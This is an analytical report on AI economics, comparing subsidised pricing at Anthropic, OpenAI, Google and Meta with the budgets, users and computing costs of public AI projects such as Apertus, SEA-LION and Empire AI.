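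A company that already shows advertisements to a billion people could plausibly earn 18 cents a month from each, so free text chat is much easier to fund than a programmer's $200 plan. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has promised not to show advertisements, so its paying customers and investors have to cover the cost of its free users.

### Anthropic's accounts

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the documents for a planned share listing. The company states on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The quarterly figures are unaudited, but they are still far better evidence than outside estimates. The table's first-quarter figures for computing and operating result are calculated from totals for longer periods.

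| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing, including training | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The improvement is recent. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025.

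*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. The company rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. The donation charges involved no cash and were unrelated to the cost of providing AI. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

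Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. Investors who buy convertible notes lend the company money that they can later exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, the company owes these investors more, and accountants record the increase as a loss even though no money has left the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains the loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year the same way. Losses of this kind show that investors valued Anthropic more highly, not that it sold its services below cost.

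Anthropic as a whole therefore earns easily enough to cover the computing behind its services and its training costs. After staff, marketing and all other costs, it roughly breaks even. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash in the first nine months of the year, although paying staff partly in shares makes this figure look better than the operating result.

The invented company in Section 1 could have stopped training and kept selling its existing model at a profit. That would be much riskier for Anthropic. Azhar (2026) finds in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers move to the newest version when there is one, so some might stay if Anthropic stopped releasing new models, but many would probably switch to a rival that continued. Training is therefore close to a running cost, and prices have to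 cover it if the company is to keep its customers without investors' money.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and must pay half of that before 2031. The $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

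These commitments pay for capacity that future customers are supposed to use, so they don't mean that today's prices are below cost. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic would still have to pay for idle chips. Answering one more request would then cost it very little, so it would have good reason to cut prices to attract more work. Large commitments could therefore make AI cheaper in a slump, even though one might expect companies in financial trouble to charge more.

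### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives these figures and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI therefore spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in, up from a reported $2.35 in 2024.

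Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Unless much of that was for something other than computing, OpenAI's computing bill was larger than its revenue. But the bill includes research and training, so OpenAI may still have earned a margin on answering requests, as Epoch AI thought likely. Axios reports a projection that OpenAI would use up $14 billion of cash in 2026, compared with $8 billion or $9 billion in 2025. On that projection, investors were still paying for a large part of OpenAI's activity, and the amount was growing.

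Google and Meta can support AI with profits from other businesses. Google runs its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, which Sacra thinks may make inference cheaper. It also builds Gemini into its search engine, office software and phones, so outsiders can't easily separate Gemini's costs and revenue from those of Google's other businesses. A low Gemini price could reflect low costs, a subsidy from search advertising, or both.

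PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), a report for investors, says that Meta sells its Muse Spark model "near or below cost" and can afford to because of its advertising income. PitchBook thinks Meta aims to make AI models a cheap commodity and doesn't need to profit from them itself. If so, this subsidy could last longer than one funded by venture capital. PitchBook doesn't specify which costs it means.

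### Prices rose in spring and fell from August

Prices rose for the heaviest users in spring 2026. Anthropic had already begun moving large companies from plans with generous included use to $20 per employee plus API prices for all usage, and many customers found out when they renewed their contracts. OpenAI made a similar change in April, and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also moved to billing by usage. New models also cost more. Willison calculates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had twice the API price of its predecessor, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as the model before it.

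Anthropic also began to restrict what flat plans covered. In April it stopped subscribers from using their plans to run heavy workloads through other companies' software. In June it launched Fable 5 at about double the API price of Opus 4.8, and planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks before charging by usage. It never tried this plan, because it suspended Fable 5 within days over US government concerns about security and exports. By October subscribers could use Fable 5's successor for up to half of their allowance.

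Customers noticed their AI bills. A consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). In June OpenAI was considering steep price cuts to win business customers back from Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bonggolto's *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (2026).

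By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and Anthropic had launched Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes the price war to customers switching to cheaper Chinese models. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reports that in September the two companies released lower-cost versions of their main models within hours of each other.

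OpenAI's price for Luna is the API price most likely to be below the cost of serving one more request. OpenAI's finance chief said that cutting the price by 80% had increased use tenfold. That would double revenue but require ten times the computing. If computing had cost 25 cents for each dollar of sales at the old price, OpenAI would now receive 20 cents for work that cost it 25. The new price covers the cost of computing only if Luna's margin had been above 80% or the model has become cheaper to run.

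The price war has had only a mild effect on Anthropic so far. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. In October, software companies that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI said Anthropic had begun ending discounts as soon as a customer reached its contract limit, while OpenAI was more lenient.

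Subscription terms mostly improved over the summer. TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026), a small independent tracker, recorded eight changes to OpenAI's plans between early August and 20 September, and classed five as improvements and three as neutral. It also recorded two changes to GitHub Copilot, both improvements. Soon afterwards, OpenAI halved the allowance on its $200 plan, which worsened terms for its heaviest users.

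### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

Companies that host the same open-weight model compete mainly on price, speed and reliability, which should push their prices close to the cost of running it. Companies with closed models can charge extra for better answers, but if they charge too much, customers will move to an open model. Uber never faced this kind of competition, because rivals could not copy its supply of drivers the way hosting companies can copy an open model.

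Customers are using open-weight models. Sacra reports that Cursor, a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. American hosts run Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes one common objection to Chinese AI. Matt Rogers, the head of the appliance maker Mill, told Axios that some open models are "as good without the price tag".

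But the limit is loose for the most difficult work. In the study that Eastwood reported, most use still went to the more expensive closed models. One explanation, from PitchBook, is that a cheaper model can cost more overall if it makes more mistakes. Suppose an employee spends $20 worth of time fixing each failed task. A model that charges 50 cents a task and fails one time in five costs $4.50 a task on average, while a model that charges four times as much but fails only one time in 20 costs $3.

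As open models make fewer mistakes, that advantage shrinks. If the cheap model's failure rate in the example fell to one in ten, its real cost would drop to $2.50, and the expensive model could compete only at $1.50 or less. A company trying to recoup past losses would therefore have to stay well ahead of the open models for years. That would be easiest in complex programming and hardest in routine translation or summaries. This limit on prices lasts only as long as companies keep releasing good open models.

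### How far the Uber pattern fits

In this table, "above" means that the price is above cost and "below" means that it is below.

| Product | Serving one more request | All computing for the service | Everything, including training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat plans, heavy users | Below | Below | Below |
| Flat plans, all subscribers | Unclear | Unclear | Probably below |
| API sales, Anthropic | Above | Above | Close to cost or above |
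| API sales, OpenAI | Probably above, except perhaps the cheapest models | Unclear | Probably below |
| Free tiers | Below, before advertising | Below, before advertising | Below, before advertising |

Flat-rate plans for heavy users most resemble Uber's early fares. Programmers got used to a very good deal, and companies then began to withdraw it. OpenAI's October cut to the allowance doubled the price per token for anyone who used all of it, a larger increase than Uber passengers saw over several years. Someone who used only a tenth wasn't affected. Companies have little reason to raise prices for light users, whose fees probably already cover the cost of serving them and who could switch to a free tier.

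API sales don't fit the pattern well, because Anthropic's API customers pay for the computing they use and for much of the company's research. Prices have also both risen and fallen within a year. If OpenAI has to raise more money from customers once it lists its shares, competition from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies may make that difficult.

Free chat is more like commercial television, which advertising has supported for decades, than like Uber. Companies may add more advertisements or give free users a weaker model, but they don't need to start charging. Uber also had to keep paying drivers for every trip, while the computing needed for an ordinary answer keeps getting cheaper.

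AI fits Wansley and Weinstein's pattern best in how early investors profit. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, so early shareholders could sell at an enormous profit after a listing. But low prices have not driven rivals out. The number of strong AI companies has not fallen, and some of the newest competitors are the ones cutting prices.

A public chatbot competes mainly with free tiers, so it can't count on gaining users if private platforms raise their prices. A public service for programmers has better prospects, because heavy users face tighter limits and large bills, so they already have a reason to try the open-weight models that a public data centre could run. But it would still have to compete with commercial hosts that offer the same models at close to cost.

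## What public and nonprofit AI projects have built, and who uses and pays for them

Public AI projects have mostly kept their funding so far, but few ordinary people use them. The busiest public chat service with published figures has thousands of users a day, while ChatGPT has more than a billion a week. Projects that give researchers computing time cannot meet demand. Public models have a modest number of users who need a particular language or want to keep documents in-house. Almost every project depends on large private companies for chips, cloud computing or models.

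| Project | Main backers | What it provides | Intended users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public AI Inference Utility | Foundations and donors of computing | Free chat and developer access to public models | General public, developers |
| Current AI | France, foundations, technology companies | Grants, and the chatbot Alpha Chat | General public, public-interest projects |
| Apertus | Swiss public universities | Fully open language model | Developers, public offices, researchers |
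| SEA-LION | Singapore's government | Models for Southeast Asian languages | Developers and companies in the region |
| ALIA | Spain's government | Models for Spain's languages | Developers working in those languages |
| Empire AI | New York State, universities, donors | Computing time | Researchers at ten institutions |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | US government and technology companies | Computing time, models and tools | American researchers |

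### Chat services for the general public

Public AI's Inference Utility comes closest to a public ChatGPT. Public AI's *About us* page lists Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as funders. Cloud companies and public supercomputing centres in several countries donate the computing power.

The Utility attracted more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in its first week, in September 2025, according to Public AI. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users a month later, or more than 50,000 for each of the Utility's. The comparison may overstate the Utility's regular use, because news coverage of a launch brings in people who never return. The only later figure is vague and comes from people who work for Amazon, Intel and Public AI itself. In *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, Jourdan, Bailón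 Humpert and colleagues say the Utility has served "thousands of active users daily".

The service also costs very little to run. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes a plan to run 24 Nvidia chips in Zurich for three months on about $124,000 of Amazon Web Services credits. The team planned for about 2,500 simultaneous users, half the peak at Meta's launch of Llama 3. The credits lasted much longer than expected, which Public AI attributes to using the chips efficiently and sending some traffic elsewhere. Quiet periods between the peaks would also have helped.

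Public AI can't rely on donations indefinitely, so it also hopes for income from advertising, paid tiers and government contributions. Advertising looks unpromising at this size. The Zurich servers were planned to cost about $41,000 a month. If the service had 20,000 monthly users, advertisers would have to pay about $2 per user each month to cover those servers alone. OpenAI is trying a similar mix with far more users. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reports that the company expected a cheap tier with advertisements to attract new users in 2026 and persuade tens of millions of existing subscribers to downgrade. Government money is the more realistic hope for the Utility, which already gives public laboratories a way to show people their models.

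Current AI has much more money. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reports that Current AI started in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, and others including Google and Salesforce. It hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, which at an even pace would mean about $700 million after seventeen months. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that commitments at that point were still only a little above $400 million, and that the organisation had just started spending. The French government's share was €100 million.

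Alpha Chat, Current AI's chatbot, took seven weeks to build because the team could start from Apertus and other open software. EPFL reports that it shows people how much time and energy they have used and lets them delete all their data with one click. Current AI has not published figures for how many people use it. With $400 million in backing, Alpha Chat could stay open for years with hardly any users, so its survival would be weak evidence that the public wanted it.

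A government can also buy its citizens access to a chatbot. In May 2026, OpenAI and the government of Malta announced that all Maltese citizens would get ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, along with a course on using AI (OpenAI, 2026). Malta gets a better product than any public laboratory could offer today, but it gains no model of its own and few engineers who know how to run one.

### Models for others to build on

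Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* reports that the Swiss government has spent about CHF100 million on Alps, the supercomputer that trained Apertus, and has committed CHF20 million through 2028 to the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops the model. It puts management and electricity at about CHF10 million more a year. Industry partners and donors also contribute, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*.

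Apertus shares this money and computing with other research. EPFL reports that the initiative gave research projects 8.5 million GPU hours in one round of grants (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Apertus already uses a significant share of the country's public computing, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about how to divide that computing.

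The best-documented users of Apertus have specific reasons for choosing it. Ticino's migration office can use it to translate personal documents in several languages without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs it on a local machine to prepare political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to the Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS, 2026). Researchers at EPFL have built medical models on it, and Lavrovsky knows of more than 100 adapted versions. CSCS has also begun running Apertus 1.5 for Swiss academics, so a supercomputing centre can serve a model continuously, at least to a limited group.

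The Swiss Federal Chancellery told Swissinfo that the continuing cost of staff and infrastructure raises doubts about whether Switzerland can sustain its own AI. It also said open models such as Apertus offer no extra stability, because volunteers around the world maintain them. The concern about cost is reasonable, particularly when the government is cutting research budgets. But volunteer maintenance doesn't describe Apertus well, since two federal universities lead its development and plan to release version 2.0 in 2027.

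Singapore started SEA-LION in 2023 to serve languages that American and Chinese models handled poorly. It shares a S$70 million (about US$51 million) programme with a second national model, MERaLiON. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, the minister of state described SEA-LION as a model that understands the region, "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards".

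By May 2025 people had downloaded SEA-LION about 235,000 times, and the Indonesian technology group GoTo had built it into its own AI, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore's Sea-Lion AI model gains traction with firms like Indonesia's GoTo Group* (2025). Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes migrant workers in Thailand using it to resolve legal disputes across borders. Neither source gives the number of regular users.

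SEA-LION has stayed useful partly by becoming less ambitious and adapting models from larger developers instead of training its own. One version released in November 2025 starts from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the project added 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, or about 0.3% as much. On a test of the region's languages, the resulting model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, some of them much larger. AI Singapore, which runs SEA-LION, helped develop that test, so the ranking is weaker evidence than an independent one.

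Spain announced ALIA, its public AI project, in January 2025. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates the project and trains its models on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer. Cominassi and Bani, in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, say the models cover Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. They treat ALIA as proof that public investment can produce open models. It does show that, but they don't give its budget or number of users, which taxpayers would need to judge whether the models were worth building.

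National projects also compete for computing. Tan and colleagues list separate public models for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian, Italian and French. They say the models worked for their own languages, but Europe's public computing was split among too many projects for any of them to build a leading model. European governments have since moved towards joint projects. The largest, OpenEuroLLM, brings together 20 institutions and has access to more than 10 million GPU hours on four supercomputers. Tan and colleagues, who support the project, call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" compared with Qwen and other leading open models.

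### Computing for researchers

Empire AI gives researchers at ten New York universities and institutes free time on shared computers in Buffalo, but it doesn't offer the public a model or a chatbot. It has more than $500 million in public and private backing, including up to $340 million from the state, according to CNYBJ, a regional business journal.

The Simons Foundation donated Empire AI's first machine, Alpha, which started work in October 2024. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) found that Alpha had supported 139 projects and more than 500 researchers by November 2025. The second machine, Beta, cost $40 million and uses 288 Nvidia B200 chips. More than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta when it came fully online in August 2026, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026).

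The long queue shows that Empire AI has plenty of users, but because they don't pay for access, it doesn't prove that the research is worth the money. In a report written on behalf of a group called Friends of Empire AI, HR&A Advisors estimated that Empire AI could raise research productivity by $266 million a year, which would return more than five times the investment over ten years. That projection is less reliable than the counts of projects and researchers because it assumes that researchers can more than double their productivity and that important industries adopt the results.

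The National AI Research Resource has a similar purpose but much less secure funding. In 2023 an official task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot, which started in January 2024, has relied mostly on donations from companies. It gives researchers access they might not otherwise afford, but a few companies could shrink the programme by giving less.

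### How the budgets compare

OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, or about $93 million a day. The table shows how long OpenAI would have taken to spend each project's money at that rate.

| Project | Money | Time for OpenAI to spend as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference Utility, Zurich servers for three months | $124,000 | Just under 2 minutes |
| SEA-LION and MERaLiON | $51 million | 13 hours |
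| Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative | About $150 million | 1.6 days |
| Current AI | $400 million | 4.3 days |
| Empire AI | $500 million | 5.4 days |

The figures for public projects cover several years and include buildings and machines that will last, so the gap in annual spending is even wider. Most of these projects don't need to match OpenAI, because they are not trying to serve a billion people or build the most capable model. But it is very unlikely that any of them could become a general-purpose rival to ChatGPT without far more money.

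Private companies can also outspend a public project in its own country. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to a partnership with Singapore's government, according to the Economic Development Board's *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment*, which is more than four times the budget of the national model programme. The partnership covers training and applied projects as well as access to AI, so it doesn't replace SEA-LION. But it will give Singaporean agencies and companies plenty of help in adopting the private alternative.

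### Whether specialised projects lose users too

Projects for researchers, speakers of small languages and public agencies don't need to win over the general public, but some of their users can still choose a private service. Similarly, Aspen Digital expects Empire AI and SEA-LION to compete with private AI to different degrees because they have different aims.

Of these projects, Empire AI is the safest from private competition. Researchers who want to train a model or run a large simulation need hours on powerful chips, which a free ChatGPT account doesn't provide. Renting the chips from a cloud company would use up much of a typical research grant. Better chatbots may increase demand for Empire AI if they help researchers write programs that need more computing.

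Apertus is more exposed to competition from private models. The Swiss canton of Ticino chose it to translate sensitive documents, but ZüriCityGPT, which answers questions from Zurich residents, uses OpenAI's models. Liip, the agency behind ZüriCityGPT, tested Apertus 1.5 but found that it still fell short on the most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* says the tool ran on GPT-5.4-nano for most of July 2026 and then moved to GPT-5.6 Luna.

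Some of the errors came from the search software used with the model. Liip told Swissinfo that Apertus gave the wrong population for Zurich in one test partly because the software had failed to find the latest figure. Better software might therefore win Apertus some of this work. Privacy probably matters less for a city information service than in Ticino, since most questions to the service don't involve confidential documents.

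SEA-LION faces a slower threat. Its users chose it because global models were weak in their languages, but those models are improving. A developer in Bangkok can already download Qwen. If the next version handles Thai as well as SEA-LION does, the developer has little reason to wait for Singapore's adaptation of it. The project could still contribute its data and tests, which would help the region's speakers even if nobody used its models.

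In these cases the private service's main advantage is quality, and the subsidy matters only insofar as it pays for that quality. Liip can download Apertus for free but still prefers a model it has to pay for.

### Delays and retreats

None of the seven projects has closed, but the oldest are only a few years old, and failed projects tend to attract less attention than new ones. The setbacks so far have been smaller. SEA-LION largely gave up training its own models, and Current AI's fundraising has slowed.

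Empire AI is behind schedule. HR&A Advisors expected Beta in early 2026, but it wasn't fully running until August. Empire AI's *Press Releases* once described the permanent computing centre as on schedule for 2026, but Governor Hochul's office now expects it by the end of 2027. Delays matter more for AI than for most public works because the chips become outdated quickly. Even so, Empire AI does not seem to have lost users or political support because of them. The federal National Science Foundation has since announced its own regional computing centres, and Hochul's office says New York was the model for them.

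Contrary to what the displacement argument predicts, people's preference for ChatGPT has not led legislators or donors to withdraw money from these projects. Where projects have scaled back their ambitions, the likelier reason is that training competitive models costs too much.

### Building on the incumbents' technology

In 2021 two American research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, objected to the plan for a National AI Research Resource. They argued that the government would probably get the computing from the large technology companies, so a programme meant to spread power over AI would strengthen the companies that already held it and make researchers even more dependent on them.

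The Inference Utility gives this objection some support. Public AI's *Become an Inference Partner* invites partners to show that public AI can work "outside the orbit of big tech". Yet Amazon supplies the utility's Zurich servers, login system, database and safety filter. Public money paid to train Apertus, and Amazon can now sell the computing to run it. Jourdan and colleagues describe the free service as a place where organisations can try the model before paying to run it themselves, for example on Amazon, and their article ends by inviting readers to contact their Amazon account team.

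Tan and colleagues concede that Meta and other companies with open models would benefit if governments paid to run those models, because cheaper computing leaves more profit for whoever builds products on top of them.

Hardware purchases also send public money to incumbents. Empire AI plans to spend $196 million on construction and equipment between 2024 and 2027, of which $90 million will go to suppliers and contractors in New York. The other $106 million will leave the state, and much of it presumably pays for Nvidia's chips. These sums are too small to matter much to Nvidia or Amazon. The more serious objection is that a supplier could later change its terms, and the project would have to accept them.

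The projects mainly reply that they can use several suppliers. The Utility's chat software is open source, and it sent a large part of its early traffic to Exoscale in Austria and the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany. When the Amazon credits for its Nvidia chips were due to run out, it began moving smaller models to cheaper Intel processors, but these were also in Amazon's data centres, so it still relied on Amazon for hosting. It would probably survive losing Amazon, though its engineers would have a few difficult weeks replacing the login system and the database.

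AI Singapore likewise builds versions of SEA-LION on models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and the Swiss universities. Leslie Teo, who leads its AI products, told Computer Weekly that working with Alibaba would make SEA-LION more representative of Southeast Asia. Mark Pereira, who manages its partnerships, told Thian that the project should find its own place in the wider AI system instead of reinventing everything. That is sensible on a budget of S$70 million, though it means Singapore has to wait for other developers to release their models.

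A project's dependence on its suppliers varies with what they provide. Donated cloud credits can end within months. A computer the project owns keeps working for years even if the manufacturer refuses to sell the project another, and downloaded model weights last as long as somebody keeps a copy. By this standard, Empire AI and Apertus are considerably more independent than the Utility or the American pilot, although all four have used Nvidia chips.

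Public projects can also supply one another. Apertus provides the model for Alpha Chat and for one version of SEA-LION, and the Utility hosts ALIA and the European model EuroLLM. AI Singapore chose Apertus because it could see exactly what data the Swiss had used, whereas companies such as Alibaba don't fully disclose theirs.

No public project has an equivalent solution for chips. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs EPFL's AI centre, told Swissinfo that controlling every level of the supply chain is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". The risk comes from governments as well as companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule limiting which countries could freely import advanced AI chips, and Switzerland was not exempt. The Trump administration dropped the rule a few months later, but Switzerland had no say in either decision.

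## What it costs a public service to keep up with private models

A public service can stay roughly three to ten months behind the best private models by running models that other organisations give away. The computing can cost as little as $2,000 a month, although a small service will usually pay more per answer than a cheap private service charges. Training a model as good as the best private ones would probably cost billions of dollars a year.

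### Three strategies

A public body can train a frontier model, train a smaller one and publish everything about it, or host an open-weight model that someone else trained.

| Strategy | Rough cost of computing | Distance behind the best private models | How long it stays current |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train a frontier model | Probably billions of dollars a year | None, if it succeeds | A few months |
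| Train a smaller, fully open model | Tens of millions of dollars | Nearly three years for the first Apertus | Already behind on release, so it depends on the purpose |
| Host an open-weight model | From about $2,000 a month | Three to ten months | The host can switch when a better one appears |

Anthropic's spending gives an idea of what the frontier costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the company's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third-quarter rate, up from $433 million in 2023. Much of that computing serves customers, so a public laboratory with few users would need less. But even if training took only a quarter of it, that would cost about $10 billion a year. The estimated six-year budget of $2.6 billion for the full version of the US National AI Research Resource would cover about three months of such training. Keeping up is also getting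 more expensive, since Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

A frontier model also loses its lead quickly. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 64 days earlier. A government that had spent billions to match Fable 5.1 would have had a better model than those available for free for about two months. It might still think the money well spent if it wanted engineers who knew how to train such models.

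Most rich countries can afford to build smaller models. The joint European project OpenEuroLLM has 10 million GPU hours available. At the $2.74 an hour that customers were paying for Nvidia's H100 chip in October 2026, those hours would cost about $27 million, which Anthropic spends in about six hours. Staff and data cost extra. Models built on this budget will be much less capable than the private ones, as with the first Apertus, which only roughly matched the original ChatGPT.

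The main reason to accept that gap is openness. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. A public body that needs to know what data a model was trained on therefore has few alternatives to a model like Apertus. One that mainly needs better performance in a neglected language can adapt somebody else's model, as Singapore has done with SEA-LION.

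### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model by finding the first day the public could use a closed model with at least the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

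The best open model falls further behind private models every day until somebody releases a better one. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because nothing had replaced it. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 started 130 days behind in 2025.

Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI's index shows an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. An earlier analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle new questions from citizens.

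Even a ten-month gap would be much smaller than the one between Apertus and its private rivals. So model quality need not be the main obstacle for most public services, provided they are willing to use a foreign company's model and can afford to run it. The best open models are far bigger than the ones a small service can run on a single chip. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026). That is 20 times the price of the cheapest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

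### Falling costs help a service with a fixed purpose

The cost of getting an AI model to reach a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated this for Epoch AI by finding the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents each.

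The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra. The slower rate is safer for a public service to plan with, because most public services do work that AI has been able to do for some time.

Suppose a canton spends $100,000 a year on computing to translate documents, and the translations are good enough. At the slower rate, the same work would cost about $21,000 next year and $4,500 the year after. A model that is good enough at translation stays good enough even if OpenAI releases a better one.

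A service that promises the newest capabilities gets no such saving. In June 2026, Anthropic's best public model cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Its successor in November cost $8 and $40, a fall of 20% in five months. Over the same period, a 13-fold annual fall would have cut the price of June's level of performance by about two thirds. The public service would miss most of the saving on older models because it would have to keep moving to new and expensive ones.

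The 13-fold figure may not be a reliable guide to how fast costs are falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates from other research that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that the 13-fold figure measures prices, which investors may be subsidising, so costs may have fallen more slowly.

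Newer chips explain only a small part of the fall. In the tests behind SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings*, Nvidia's B200 chip ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b about five times as fast as the older H100. The B200 cost about twice as much to rent in September 2026, so its cost per token was less than half the H100's. The rest has to come from better software and smaller models that do the work of larger ones. A public host can use those too, but only after somebody publishes them.

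Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' models also get cheaper for the same performance. A canton's translation service may therefore become very cheap to run and still cost more per page than a private one.

### What a million tokens costs

The cost of each unit of output depends on how busy the service is:

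Unit cost = running cost + fixed cost ÷ (capacity × utilisation)

The running cost is what one more unit of output adds to the bill. The fixed cost is what the service pays each hour even if nobody uses it. Capacity is the most it could produce in that hour, and utilisation is the share of that capacity people use. Cloud companies normally include electricity in the rent for a chip, so a service that rents has almost no running cost, and its cost per unit depends mostly on utilisation.

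OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, fits on one H100 chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*, the chip can process 8,973 tokens a second, or 32.3 million an hour, while giving each user 50 tokens a second. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an average of $2.74 an hour for actual rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. At full capacity and the lower rent, a million tokens would cost 8.5 cents. At 30% utilisation, a public service would pay the same rent for 9.7 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens would cost 28 cents.

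For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written. Anthropic and Meta charge the same for their cheapest models. In the SemiAnalysis test, the model read eight tokens for every one it wrote. At that ratio, nine million tokens from Luna would cost $1.30, an average of 14.4 cents per million.

| Cost of an H100 per hour | Cost per million tokens at 10% utilisation | At 30% | At 70% | Utilisation needed to match Luna |
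| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.17, estimate for a very large cloud company | 36 cents | 12 cents | 5 cents | 25% |
| $2.74, actual rentals | 85 cents | 28 cents | 12 cents | 59% |
| $3.53, advertised rent | 109 cents | 36 cents | 16 cents | 76% |

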